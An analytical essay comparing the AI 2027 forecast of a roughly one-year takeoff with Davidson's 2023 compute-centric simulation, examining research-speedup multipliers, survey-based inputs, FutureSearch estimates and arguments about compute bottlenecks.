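The range is so wide because nobody knows how much harder software research gets as the best ideas run out. The human-only estimate for SIAR to ASI has a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Even AI that works hundreds of times faster than people can't get through a million years of research this century. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper figure is probably too high, but they keep it because progress from software alone could conceivably slow nearly to a stop before ASI if training compute never increased.

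The one-year median falls between two very different kinds of run. In one, AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder, and the takeoff is over within months. In the other, AI stalls somewhere above the level of the best human researchers, and more research hardly helps. A modest change in the weight AI 2027 gives each kind could move the median a long way, so the forecast is much less settled than the headline "about a year" sounds.

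The range also leaves out a major source of uncertainty, because every run uses the same multipliers, which the authors describe as guesses that could be much too high or too low. They list this omission among the forecast's limitations and say they didn't have time to include the uncertainty.

### The FutureSearch forecasts

As a partial check, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for their own estimates. Four of them forecast the time from SC to SAR, with a combined median of 0.55 years and an interval from zero to 2.1 years. This median puts the SAR in October 2027, three months later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. Three of them also forecast the time from SAR to SIAR, assuming that the SAR arrives in 2027. Their median was one year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years.

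The FutureSearch forecasters think the research needed to get from SAR to SIAR is easier. Their median human-only time is 11.5 years, compared with 19 for Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the top of their interval is 27 years rather than 380. Dividing 11.5 years of work by their median of one calendar year gives an average speedup of about 12, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply about 64. So the disagreement seems to be mostly about how much AI accelerates research. The comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians needn't match the typical forecaster's speedup, and three people are a very small sample.

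The FutureSearch forecasters expect a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do in the typical case, but they give less weight to a very slow one, at least as far as the SIAR. The upper end of their interval for SAR to SIAR is 2.1 years, compared with about six for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The forecast includes no FutureSearch estimate for the last step to ASI.

All these estimates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, which is unusually early. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz gives FutureSearch's own median date for its arrival as 2033. Without the 2027 assumption, the forecasters would probably also predict a slower takeoff.

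### The objection that the inputs are guesswork

In the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, calls the forecast extremely thorough and forthright, and a better model than he could have built. But he doesn't consider it strong evidence for any particular date, because it relies on a series of intuitive guesses, each building on the last. Confidence in the final result should therefore be much lower than in any single step.

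His main example is the estimate for SIAR to ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this gap in units of the step from SAR to SIAR. They guess that an AI needs a bit less than one more such step to lead the best researchers in the whole field by as much as the SIAR leads those in one company, and about half a step more to become equally good at every other cognitive task. The total is about 1.25 steps, which they round up to 1.5 because they expect progress to get harder.

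A commenter on Newman's post found the second of these guesses badly under-argued, given how much the forecast depends on it, and asked why an AI that is brilliant at AI research should need so little extra to become brilliant at everything else. One of the forecast's authors replied that the skills needed for long and varied research projects should transfer to other fields, and that an AI that learns from very few examples could quickly pick up whatever knowledge it lacks. The author agreed that the forecast doesn't justify the point thoroughly, and said the team hadn't got around to it.

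This guess affects the length of the tail much more than the median. By the time AI reaches the SIAR, it works so quickly that another century of human-only research would add only about two months. The guess about the SAR matters far more, and it also influences the later estimates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post about the forecasters' newer model, says they "crudely estimated" how fast research gets harder by working backwards from the human-only time to the SAR. If the estimate for the SAR is wrong, the 19 and 95 years are probably wrong in the same direction.

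Kokotajlo chose some of the inputs and Lifland chose others. They didn't have time to estimate each one independently, so few have a second estimate. Both found the resulting distributions plausible, but the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view. Lifland told AXRP that human-only time is the method's biggest weakness, because it's hard to know how to even ask about it. Researchers can say how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, but nobody has experience of trying to improve a superhuman coder without being allowed to use it.

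In their December 2025 note, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that forecasters have to rely on judgment because there isn't enough evidence to predict takeoff speeds by extrapolation alone. They are also wary of relying too much on mathematical models like Davidson's to predict new kinds of ability, and consider estimates for specific milestones a useful complement. The post about the newer model adds that everyone who thinks about the future of AI weighs many arguments by intuition, and that building a model lets other people see the assumptions and change them. This is a good reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't make the one-year median any more reliable than the guesses.

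Newman also suspects that the guesses are biased toward faster progress. People usually underestimate how long a complicated project will take, even when they have done similar ones before, because surprises are more likely to cause delays than to save time. In his later essay for Second Thoughts, he cites Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule of thumb that engineers generally have to redesign a distributed computer system every time it grows by a factor of 100, while AI 2027 has research speeding up by a factor of thousands.

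One of the forecast's authors accepted that this might be a fair criticism and that they probably need to correct for the bias, to the extent that their method resembles project planning. Another commenter replied that the bias affects only the human-only times, which are already quite long. An unexpected problem that delays people and AI equally doesn't change the multiplier. Newman answered that some delays apply only to AI. For instance, a company might need time to adopt a new model throughout its organisation after building it.

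Newman pointed out that making better models involves a wide range of work, some of it far from what a machine-learning PhD covers. If the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to be superhuman at all of it, 1.5 to 10 years is too short for people to get from the superhuman coder (SC) to the SAR. That range may be realistic if the SAR only has to be good at research in the narrow sense, but then it won't speed up the whole process 25-fold.

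A commenter who defended the forecast replied that the broad definition is the right one, and that a SAR would probably match the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. An AI that can do the best researcher's job must be able to learn efficiently, so it can pick up most other skills as it needs them. The commenter also thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel out, but on balance the commenter expected a somewhat slower takeoff than forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

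## What stretch of progress each forecast times

Someone could accept both headline figures, because Davidson's three years end at human-level AI, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's one year continues well beyond it.

The forecasts are easier to compare if takeoff is divided at the point where AI can do all of AI research. AI 2027 calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the 2023 model, AI reaches it when it can readily automate 100% of research tasks, which the simulation tracks separately from automation of the economy as a whole.

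| Stretch of progress | 2023 model (median) | AI 2027 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | No forecast |
| From 20% to 100% of research tasks | 4.3 years | Only the last part, from SC to SAR: about 4 months |
| From full automation to superintelligence | Probably under a year | About 9 months from SAR to ASI |

The milestones don't match exactly. A SAR has to equal the best human researcher, but Davidson only requires AI to perform as well as a human professional. His research tasks include designing better chips, while AI 2027 covers only software. His forecast for the final stretch also starts from AI that can do every kind of cognitive work, which AI 2027 would place somewhere between the SAR and ASI.

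### From full automation to superintelligence

Davidson mainly covers the period before AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. An earlier draft, which Scott Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten, gave a range of 1 to 12 months.

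The forecast is short because a company that can train AGI can also run a huge number of copies of it. In an example from Davidson's study, which Alexander reproduces, 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, they have found the easier improvements, and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.

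Suppose also that the company trained its AGI with 10³² effective FLOP over four months, so its chips do about 10²⁵ operations a second. If it uses a tenth of the chips for research and each AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, it can run 100 million AGIs. Split among them, 4 million researcher-years comes to about two weeks of work each. Davidson puts the first doubling at a month or less.

This simple division assumes that 100 million researchers can work side by side without getting in each other's way. Davidson also notes that software might have become even harder to improve by then, or that the AGIs might have to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that last months. He adds that if AGI turned out to need less than 10²⁸ FLOP, the company might not have enough chips to run many copies. He still expects that superintelligence could arrive within a year.

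Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are nine months apart, so the two forecasts differ little on how fast AI improves once it can do all the research.

The two forecasts reach similar numbers under different assumptions about computing power. Davidson expects AI to spend years improving chip designs and speeding up chip factories before AGI arrives, so computing power may be growing very rapidly by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that training compute doesn't grow, so all the progress has to come from better software. If both made the same assumption about computing power, their forecasts would probably differ more.

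The agreement is also weak evidence that the number is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Davidson's main model is not designed to predict what happens after AI takes over all of AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds that neither the creators of the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) nor those of GATE, a later Epoch AI model that builds on it, claim that their model handles this period well. Davidson's "less than a year" is mostly a judgment about how much work a vast number of AGIs could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland's nine months come from their own guesses, which they made after reading his study.

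### Why research tasks take longer than the whole economy

Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the years before full automation. The usual comparison for this period, three years in the 2023 forecast against one in AI 2027, understates how slow the 2023 forecast is, because AI 2027 is about AI research, where Davidson expects a slower takeoff.

| Years from 20% to 100% | Whole economy | Software and hardware research |
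|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Simulation, median | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Simulation, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own median | 3 | 5 |

Research takes longer, even though the model treats it as easier to automate, because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, while progress is still fairly slow. By the time AI reaches 20% of the whole economy, it may already be doing most of the research, so progress is much faster.

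For example, suppose AI can automate 20% of research tasks in January 2030 and 20% of the economy's tasks in June 2031. Progress is so fast by the end that the two finish only a month apart, in April and May 2034. Automating research therefore takes 4.3 years and automating the economy 2.9, even though research is ahead throughout.

Davidson gives only about a 10% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of research tasks within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the time from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is about four months, but the SC is already well past 20%.

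### Where a superhuman coder would fall on the scale

To compare the four months with the 4.3 years, we'd need to know what share of research tasks a superhuman coder can do. None of the forecasters gives a figure, and their other estimates fit any share from about 40% to nearly 100%.

One way to estimate the share is to work backwards from the speedup. In Davidson's model, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. His best guess is that with unlimited copies of the AI, output rises by the cube of that factor. It can't rise further because the tasks still done by humans limit total output.

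Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder makes software research five times as fast. Putting this into Davidson's two formulas gives

> 1/(1 − x) = 5, so x = 80%
>
> 1/(1 − x)³ = 5, so x ≈ 42%

Superhuman coders would often have to wait for experiments to finish, in which case AI would have to do a larger share of the work to make research five times as fast. The lower figure may therefore be too low, even though a company could run so many of these coders.

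We can also make a crude estimate of how much of the 4.3 years would be left if we assume that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds the same amount to the share of tasks AI can do, and that effective compute grows in proportion to research output. About 15 months remain if the superhuman coder can do 42% of tasks and the cubed formula is right, and about three months if it can do 80% and the simpler formula is right. The true figures for the 2023 model are probably higher, because spending on training runs doesn't speed up as much as research does.

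There are also reasons to place the superhuman coder above 80%. It has to be much faster and more numerous than the company's coders. The automated coder, a newer milestone that Lifland described on AXRP, only has to replace them, which is closer to what Davidson means by automating a task. AI would probably reach that milestone before it became a superhuman coder. Lifland also expects that an AI able to replace a person completely will already be much better than people at most tasks.

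Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guess is that a superhuman coder's research taste would rank at about the 25th percentile of the leading company's researchers. They think an AI as useful overall as the median researcher would arrive up to three months before the superhuman coder, because excellent coding makes up for mediocre taste. Davidson's standard is a human professional, not the company's best researcher, so the superhuman coder might already meet it for nearly all research tasks. If so, most of the four months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would come after the end of his scale.

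But an AI can be as useful as the median researcher overall and still be worse at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to keep directing teams of superhuman coders, so the company would still need people for some of the most valuable work. To settle the question, someone would have to list the tasks in AI research, weight them by value and decide which ones a superhuman coder could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research only into choosing experiments and carrying them out, and don't estimate how much of the value comes from each.

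How much the forecasts disagree about this stretch depends on what share of research tasks the superhuman coder can do. If it can do about 40%, the 2023 model's predicted time from there to full automation is several times longer than AI 2027's. If it can do 80% or more, the two predictions might be similar.

### Effective compute and years of research

The forecasts also measure the distance AI has to cover in different units. The 2023 model measures it as four orders of magnitude of effective compute, ending at 10³⁶ FLOP. AI 2027 sets no compute requirement and instead measures it as 118 years of human research.

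Converting years of research into effective compute requires a rate of progress. Davidson expected software to add 0.13 OOMs a year. At that rate, the four years of human research from SC to SAR would add about half an OOM of effective compute, an eighth of his gap. Before its sixfold estimate, Epoch AI had estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year, or nearly 0.5 OOMs. At that rate, the same four years would add about 1.9 OOMs, nearly half of the gap.

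The conversion doesn't work for the later steps. At Davidson's rate, 118 years of human research would improve software by about 15 OOMs, but his simulation limits the total improvement to 12 by default. At the threefold rate, the same years would give about 56 OOMs. Each year can't improve software by the same amount, because AI 2027 assumes that research gets harder as people use up the best ideas.

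Even with a changing exchange rate, converting between effective compute and years of research would lose important information. In the 2023 model, a company can cross part of the gap without any new ideas, by buying more chips or putting more of its existing ones into a single training run, and a count of research years would leave that progress out. Some of the work in AI 2027 also has no obvious equivalent in effective compute. To teach an AI research taste, for example, engineers might spend two years designing and testing new exercises that take no more compute than the old ones.

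In Davidson's model, the length of takeoff also depends on how much compute AGI needs. In AI 2027's calculation, by contrast, the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes the same time whether the SC needed 10²⁸ FLOP or 10³⁴, unless the forecasters change their estimates in response. They did consider the SC's early date, but only when judging how hard the remaining research would be.

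### What an early superhuman coder implies

AI 2027 assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which is possible only if building one takes far less compute than Davidson's median suggests. John Crox, whose 2025 update of the 2023 simulation is discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put the best models of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the largest training run reaches roughly 2 × 10²⁹ by March 2027. Davidson's best guess for the compute needed for full automation is more than a million times higher.

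To see how much a lower requirement would matter, Davidson reran his simulation with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP for AGI.

| Result | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Takeoff in the whole economy | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Takeoff in research tasks | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
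| 10th to 90th percentile | 1.6 to 14.6 years | 1.7 to 9.1 years |

The lower requirement limits the gap and leaves companies with more spare chips when takeoff starts. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share of the world's computing power in the largest training run could rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but by only one to two if companies waited until 2030. He also correlated low requirements with rapid growth in investment, because spending can grow faster from a smaller base.

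The rerun shortens takeoff in the whole economy by about 40%, from 2.9 to 1.7 years, but takeoff in research tasks by only about 14%. The fastest tenth of the research takeoffs don't get faster. Since research is the better comparison with AI 2027, a lower requirement explains less of the difference than the 40% drop suggests. But the lower requirement may have a larger effect in AI 2027's scenario, because only about a tenth of the runs that use it reach full automation by 2027, and takeoff in those runs is probably faster than the median.

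Building AI researchers sooner can also slow takeoff, because the company has fewer chips to run them on. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that in 2027 the leading company could run the equivalent of 50,000 researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. That is roughly the labour of 1.5 million people, compared with 100 million AGIs in Davidson's example.

AI 2027 assumes that coding is automated early, not that everything is. In Davidson's model, if AI can do some tasks sooner but full automation is as hard as before, the gap between the two widens and takeoff is slower. So an early superhuman coder implies a fast takeoff only if its arrival shows that the rest of AI research is also easier than expected.

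The arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) may show only that coding is unusually easy to automate. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves point out that AI can learn from plenty of human-written code, and that checking whether code works is easier than checking whether someone chose a good experiment. They argue that most obstacles to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would have delayed the SC too. That argument is weaker if the main obstacle is judging research, because a coder mostly doesn't need to do that.

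In the newer model from the AI Futures Project, early arrival of the superhuman coder also goes with a faster takeoff. Among runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop from improving research taste than AI 2027 assumed, compared with 17% of all runs. This is partly because the team assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding will probably also improve quickly in research taste.

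Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have built far more computing power by then. The first methods to succeed may also use it very inefficiently, leaving much room for quick improvements. For both reasons, a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

### The 2023 simulation with newer data

When Crox updated the simulation in 2025, the biggest correction was to the speed of progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts had assumed. Better algorithms account for most of the difference. They were making training about three times as efficient each year, while the earlier forecasts had expected about a 30% improvement.

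Alexander writes that the new growth rates bring the model's date for AGI forward to 2030, but in Crox's own breakdown they account for only part of the change. Faster growth alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest comes from a lower estimate of the compute that full automation requires.

To get that lower estimate, Crox judged that AI from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation requires roughly six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so if 10²⁷ is enough for 2.5%, full automation requires about 2 × 10³² instead of 10³⁶. With both changes, Crox's central scenario reaches full automation in 2028. The average date is 2030 because the dates in the slower scenarios are further from 2028 than those in the faster ones.

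The 2.5% figure is the less well supported of the two changes. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, partly because the best models of the time did as well on some research engineering problems as human experts who spent about four hours on them. But success on selected problems isn't a measure of what share of a researcher's job AI could take over, and an error in this figure changes the estimate for everything that follows.

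Updating the 2023 model with newer data shortens takeoff much less than it changes the date. Going from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating all of them takes two to three years in Crox's version, compared with about four years in the original. Full automation then speeds up progress enormously. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude over the two years around full automation, with three-quarters of that growth in the year after.

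The AI Futures Project reports that the FTM, when updated for faster progress in compute and algorithms, gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. With median inputs, GATE gives 2034.

The 2023 simulation could produce dates close to those in AI 2027. When it came out, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for AGI to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, cut the gap to two orders of magnitude and doubled the returns to software research. In the resulting run, AI did 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. Even with these inputs, the simulation took about two years to get from AI doing a third of research tasks to an intelligence explosion.

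## How much automated researchers speed up software progress

The 2023 model calculates how much AI speeds up research based on the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the speedup directly for each milestone, using small surveys of AI researchers and lists of ways AI could help. Their estimated speedup keeps rising after AI has taken over every research task, because they expect AI to become much better than people at deciding which experiments to run.

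### How automation speeds up research in the 2023 model

In Davidson's simulation, research consists of many tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. Suppose a team writes code, plans experiments and interprets results. If AI can write unlimited code but do nothing else, the team gets more done, but planning and interpretation soon limit its progress.

Automation raises research output in two ways. If AI does half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the others, so output doubles as long as AI keeps up on its half. The company can also run far more AIs than the number of people they replace. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI work on the automated half would multiply output by another four, making it eight times the original.

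The estimates of 80% and 42% for the superhuman coder came from the two ends of this range, 1/(1 − x) and its cube, where *x* is the share of tasks that AI automates. The cube is a special case of a more general upper limit:

> 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is a negative number that describes how far tasks can make up for each other. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

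| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

Where the increase falls in this range depends on how many AIs the company runs, and Davidson expects that number to be large.

Each time AI halves the share of work that people still have to do, output rises by a factor of two to eight, so going from 98% to 99% automation raises output by the same factor as going from nothing to 50%. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has a similar structure, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves, but it leaves out the possibility that researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

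In Davidson's model of the economy, machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks, and neither people nor AI can replace them. Experiment compute plays the same role in software research, so a limited supply caps research output even with unlimited AI researchers. His "wild guess" is that the equivalent cap is about 100 times current output for hardware research and six times for the whole economy.

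All these factors describe how much research gets done in a year. Software progress speeds up by less, because researchers get in each other's way, and any speedup fades if new improvements become harder to find.

### Why a superhuman coder makes progress five times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up coding about 100-fold, because it is much faster than the best human coder and a company can run many copies of it. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next. To estimate the overall speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways that nearly unlimited coding would help a company get more out of its experiments.

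| Effect of having superhuman coders | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most important project | 1.5× to 3× |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2× to 2× |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2× to 2× |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1× to 1.5× |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8× to 1× |

The largest gain comes from prioritisation. Companies now divide their chips among several teams, partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If the best team today got all the compute instead of a fifth of it, it might work only 1.5 times as fast. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished, so the same team could work about five times as fast.

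Coders could also save compute by checking every experiment for bugs before it starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. At leading AI companies, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

Multiplying these estimates gives a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to 5 because extending the same method to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) gives a number they find implausibly high. They do so even though they think the list may leave out some benefits, such as better training environments and some help with choosing experiments.

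Second Thoughts objects that software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Progress also depends on compute and data, so making researchers five times as productive would speed it up by much less than five times. To make progress five times as fast, AI would have to automate well over 80% of the work or choose experiments better than the experts do.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's list partly answers this, because most of its items are ways to get more out of limited compute. But without prioritisation, the other estimates multiply to less than 3. The argument also depends on one project making good use of nearly all the company's experiment compute, and on the other projects losing little by waiting. If the SC's multiplier were 2.5 instead of 5, and the later ones stayed the same, the forecast takeoff would be almost three months longer.

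### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the SAR's multiplier in three ways.

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate sources of speedup | 417× | 130× to 1,900× |
| Start from faster researchers and adjust step by step | 26× | 8× to 139× |
| Adjust a survey about a similar scenario | 24× | 5× to 112× |

The first method starts with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by several more factors. The largest are 2 to 8 for having more AIs think about which experiments to run, and 1.5 to 5 for having them think better. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the result because it "feels too high". Their rejection also casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier, which they estimated in much the same way.

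The step-by-step method begins with a company that replaces all its researchers with digital copies that work 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so each copy gets a thirtieth as much compute for each hour it works. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this reduces each researcher's progress per working hour to 22% of its previous rate. The company therefore makes progress about seven times as fast as before (30 × 0.22).

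AI 2027 then multiplies this by 3 because there are also 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the company's best. Finally, it lowers the total to 26 because identical copies share the same weaknesses, which could reduce the speed by anywhere from 5% to 75%.

The 22% is a small arithmetical error. The forecasters' formula gives 26%, which would make the company nearly eight times as fast. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo would keep it at 7.

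For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland use an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The employees estimated how fast AI would progress if each of them had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the mean because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiply by the same 2.5 for the quality of the researchers.

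AI 2027 settles on 25 because its second and third methods give such similar estimates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same 2.5. Their intervals are also so wide that the two estimates could easily be this close by chance.

### What the surveys can support

The 2.5 and the 22% also come from surveys.

| Question | Who answered | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
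| How fast would your research go with ten times the compute? | 185 people on Twitter | 1.2× to 2×, toward the high end |
| The same question | 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | 1.18× |
| How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | The same Slack poll, 6 answers | 0.6× |
| How much faster would research go if everyone at your company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median? | 8 current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 6.25×, including 3.25× from research taste |
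| How fast would AI progress with 30 copies of each employee at 30 times the speed? | 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies | About 5× |

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the compute polls informal and nonscientific. The Slack answers about having a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to 1, and two of the six seem to come from one person, who answered separately for theoretical and empirical research. AI safety researchers also probably need less compute than people building the largest models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the median from 0.6 to 0.4, then extrapolated from a tenfold cut to a 30-fold one.

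The adjustment seems reasonable, but it makes a large difference. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 50 with the original 0.6 and about 10 with the lowest answer, 0.2.

Eight friends of the forecasters compared the best researchers with median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. They use 2.5, the square root of 6.25, because a real company already has some excellent researchers and would gain less than one where everyone was average.

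The question about 30 copies also doesn't fit AI 2027 exactly. The employees imagined that compute would keep growing, but the multiplier is based on the assumption that it hardly grows. Their answers also depended on how the interviewer asked. When they estimated each source of speedup separately, their estimates multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer. People may count the same benefit twice when they estimate the sources separately, which is another reason to distrust the list behind the SC's multiplier.

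These surveys are better than nothing, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say, and they suggest that a large AI workforce would speed up research considerably. But they can't show whether the multiplier would be 25 rather than 10 or 50, because all the respondents were guessing about a situation that nobody had experienced.

### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The next two multipliers depend on how much research taste matters. According to the survey, the best researchers have 3.25 times the research taste of the median researcher. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is by definition two such gaps above the best human researcher. Since 3.25² is about 10, Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the multiplier from 25 to 250.

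AI 2027 uses only the figure for research taste because AI would already have made engineering so fast that better engineers would add little. Using the full 6.25 would raise the SIAR's multiplier to almost 1,000. If the best researcher's taste were only twice as valuable as the median researcher's, the multiplier would be 100 and, with the later increase to ASI unchanged, the calculated takeoff would last about 14 months instead of 10.

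For artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI 2027 reuses its guess that the remaining gap is about 1.25 times the gap from SAR to SIAR, which would multiply the speed by 10^1.25, or about 18. It lowers this factor to 8 because further improvements are expected to bring smaller gains, for a total speedup of 2,000 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from differences in research taste between people to AIs far better than any person. They argue that research taste shows no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, and that evolution is unlikely to have brought humans close to the limits of intelligence. They think an AI near those limits could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. But they acknowledge that this estimate is uncertain, comparing themselves to a caveman who wades into the ocean until it gets too deep, then tries to guess its depth miles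 from shore.

In the 2023 model, once AI can do every cognitive task, better software mainly has the same effect as adding more AI workers. A shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits how much those extra workers help. Kokotajlo and Lifland, however, expect AI with better research taste to learn more from the same experiments, so the speedup can continue even if the company gets no more chips.

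### Do slow tasks put a limit on the speedup?

A common objection to very large multipliers comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computer programs. A process can't take less time than the part of it that stays slow. If researchers spend 10% of their time on work that AI can't speed up, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if everything else becomes instantaneous.

Amdahl's law is the special case of Davidson's formula in which extra work on one task can't make up at all for a shortage of another. In that case, automating 90% of the tasks increases output tenfold. Under Davidson's best guess about how tasks combine, they still hold each other back, but the increase could be as large as 1,000-fold before experiment compute became a limit.

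Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the objection covers only how long each task takes, not how well AI does it. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help at carrying them out. If the AI's experiments are three times as informative, research advances at least three times as fast, even though each experiment takes as long as before. This speedup exceeds the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to allow if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time.

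That answers the simple version of the objection well, but it supports the later multipliers more than the superhuman coder's (SC's) multiplier of 5, because an SC doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments. The SC's multiplier affects the length of the forecast takeoff more than the later ones do, because research is slowest at the beginning.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

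The more serious version of the objection is that compute limits research, because AI researchers test most ideas by training models and a company can run only so many experiments on its chips. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing.

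The speedup depends heavily on this elasticity. If researchers and compute are equally important at first, and AI provides 900 times as much labour (30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast), then, ignoring duplicated effort, research would speed up about 300-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, 30-fold with an elasticity of 1, and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily staff and compute can substitute for each other, and gets both 2.58 and roughly zero from the same data. The data cover how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the two seemed to be good substitutes, which gave the estimate of 2.58.

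But the largest AI models also grew enormously. If researchers need to test ideas on models of nearly that size, their progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though a single operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

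Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

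*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

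Kokotajlo and Lifland's extrapolation implies an elasticity of about 1, though they don't estimate it. They assume that every tenfold cut in compute reduces a researcher's speed to 40% of what it was, however little compute is left. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, each further cut would slow them more than the last, and the multiplier would be lower.

Davidson later made a similar assumption. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden consider AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each working 30 times as fast. They set the elasticity to 1 and give labour and compute equal weight. Working 30 times as fast then multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only another 2.8, because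 they duplicate some of each other's work, for a combined speedup of about 15 times.

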